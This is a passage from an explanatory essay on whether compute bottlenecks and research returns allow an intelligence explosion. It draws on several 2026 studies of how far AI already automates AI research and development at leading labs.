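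Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, a large supply of researchers can make up for scarce computing power, but when it is below 1, scarce computing power eventually limits research progress, however many researchers there are.

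*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It finds an elasticity of 2.58 if the input is raw computing power, which would mean that researchers can substitute for computing power fairly easily. If the input is instead the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, the estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers can't substitute for such experiments at all.

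Both calculations use the same history. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew so fast that experiments at their scale became more expensive.

If researchers can replace computing power, an intelligence explosion is possible when returns are high enough. If they can't, then even with unlimited AI researchers, an explosion would require each discovery to make the next so much easier that a fixed group of people could also keep accelerating progress. The paper describes this as fairly implausible.

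Its data can't settle the matter because they are based on the assumption that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing power for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A constant error would have little effect, but if the ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

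Some evidence suggests that experiments are a weaker constraint than they seem. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. In interviews for another forecast, cited by Davidson and Houlden, AI researchers thought that having only a tenth as much computing power would slow them by 40%. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size.

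Experiments that use less compute won't help, however, if only tests at the scale of the best current model are informative. A better training method makes each test more efficient, but it also lets the company train a better model with its existing machines. The next test then has to match that model, so the number of full-scale tests the company can run stays the same.

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues raise a similar problem, since most of the gains they measured came from changes that work better at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms increase a model's capability only until their quality, A, catches up with the amount of training compute, T. After that, improving A achieves nothing unless T also grows. But they suggest that developers may have found algorithms that depend on scale because their hardware kept growing, and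 might have looked for other kinds if it had not.

### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

In the basic model, enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and AI can do only some of them. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

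If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster but still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same limited supply of AI labour has to cover more tasks. An intelligence explosion therefore requires the returns to efficiency research and the returns to capability research to each exceed 1.

Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency progress and finds that efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The number of people doing research at leading AI companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Dividing the two growth rates gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

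Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the lengths of the tasks in METR's test, each doubling brings about 60% of the remaining work that only humans can do within reach of models. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to more compute. The resulting estimate for capability returns is 3.45.

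All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from their plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how much published estimates differ. A firmer result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the combinations, so it is more likely than capability to prevent an explosion.

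Better data on efficiency would help most. One of the four estimates, based on the falling price of running openly available models, would by itself give efficiency returns of about 1.4. Another, based only on the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to work equally well at every scale, would give about 0.1.

The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and this need could make an explosion less likely than these results suggest. On the other hand, if AI becomes better than the best people at choosing research directions, the model counts this only as greater efficiency. Forecasts of an explosion often give such judgement a larger role.

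### Spurts and stalls

Progress could accelerate for a while and then stall well below the ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training has two parts that each use half the computing power. By Amdahl's formula, making one part 1,000 times more efficient only about doubles the efficiency of the whole process. Progress resumes only when AI also starts to improve the other part.

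Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to contribute most where improvements are easy to check, as with a kernel whose speed a computer can measure in seconds. But a kernel that already runs at half its maximum speed can at most double in speed. Improvements to the design of large models may have much more room, but testing them is expensive. AI systems could therefore rapidly improve the code that trains them, after which progress would slow.

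A spurt might also stay narrow. A system could become far better at improving training code without becoming much better at work where success is hard to check. Its algorithms would then improve faster with little effect on the wider economy. But Cunningham and colleagues think such a system might also discover methods that make it more generally capable.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines the *generation time*, which is how long one round of the feedback loop takes. The formula for r = 1.2 treats improvement as continuous, so infinitely many doublings can fit into 275 days. Real systems improve in steps, and some steps require a training run that lasts weeks or months. As long as the generation time has some minimum, only finitely many rounds can happen in any finite period, so efficiency can't become infinite in that time.

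It can still grow very fast. If every round doubles efficiency and no round can take less than a week, the process with r = 1.2 reaches that minimum after 13 doublings, about seven months in. From then on, efficiency doubles every week. Ord considers it quite plausible that growth will accelerate while AI shortens the generation time, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

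Ord lists several reasons why an intelligence explosion might level off before software reaches its theoretical best. The system could become too large or complex to improve further, or it could lack training data for some skills. Even a perfect neural network might be much less efficient than some other kind of program that nobody has invented. Two explosions that began with different systems could therefore end at different levels.

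A longer series of measurements would not remove all the uncertainty about r. Ord shows that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless the exact form of the growth law is known, because the returns may change later. Values of r above 1 would be evidence for an explosion, but it would help to know how r had been changing and how short the generation time could become.

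### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led, under human supervision, 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. As Tadepalli describes, the company divided this work into 378 categories, weighted them by the staff time spent on each, and rated how far AI had automated them. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so the figure is not an independent measurement.

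Other figures suggest the same. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement that the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in about six months. Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a project. The model it tested in April 2026 made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

A share of 26% may still mean only a modest speedup. If AI did that part of the work instantly and the rest took people as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the time and progress would be 1.35 times faster. The effect could be larger if AI also helps people with the work they lead, or smaller if supervising AI takes much of their time.

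Cunningham and colleagues examine whether the feedback is strong enough yet. They measure AI capability with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. By their calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, Anthropic's best score rose by 16 points. Engineers at the company reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, or roughly 9% more productive per point. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

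The threshold of 15% assumes that r for training efficiency is about 1, and the engineers were probably overestimating their gains. The average over the whole period may also hide a recent rise, since models seem to add more to research with each point they gain. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun, but they do not rule out that one will begin soon.

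Anthropic's 26% can't be used to calculate r, because it concerns who supplies the research effort, E, whereas r measures how much improvement a given increase in effort brings. The share could rise to 100% while r was 0.7, and progress would then jump to a faster pace before slowing down.

For the same reason, the faster fall in pretraining loss since early 2026 does not show that r is above 1. In the basic model, a sudden tenfold increase in effort makes efficiency grow ten times as fast at first, whatever the value of r. The pace depends on r only later, as the easier improvements run out. Hardware was also still growing in 2026, which makes it harder to separate the effect of software. Outsiders would need several years of figures for research staff, computing power and efficiency at the leading companies to estimate r from this period. According to Cunningham and colleagues, there is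 almost no public data on how much those companies spend running AI systems for their own research.
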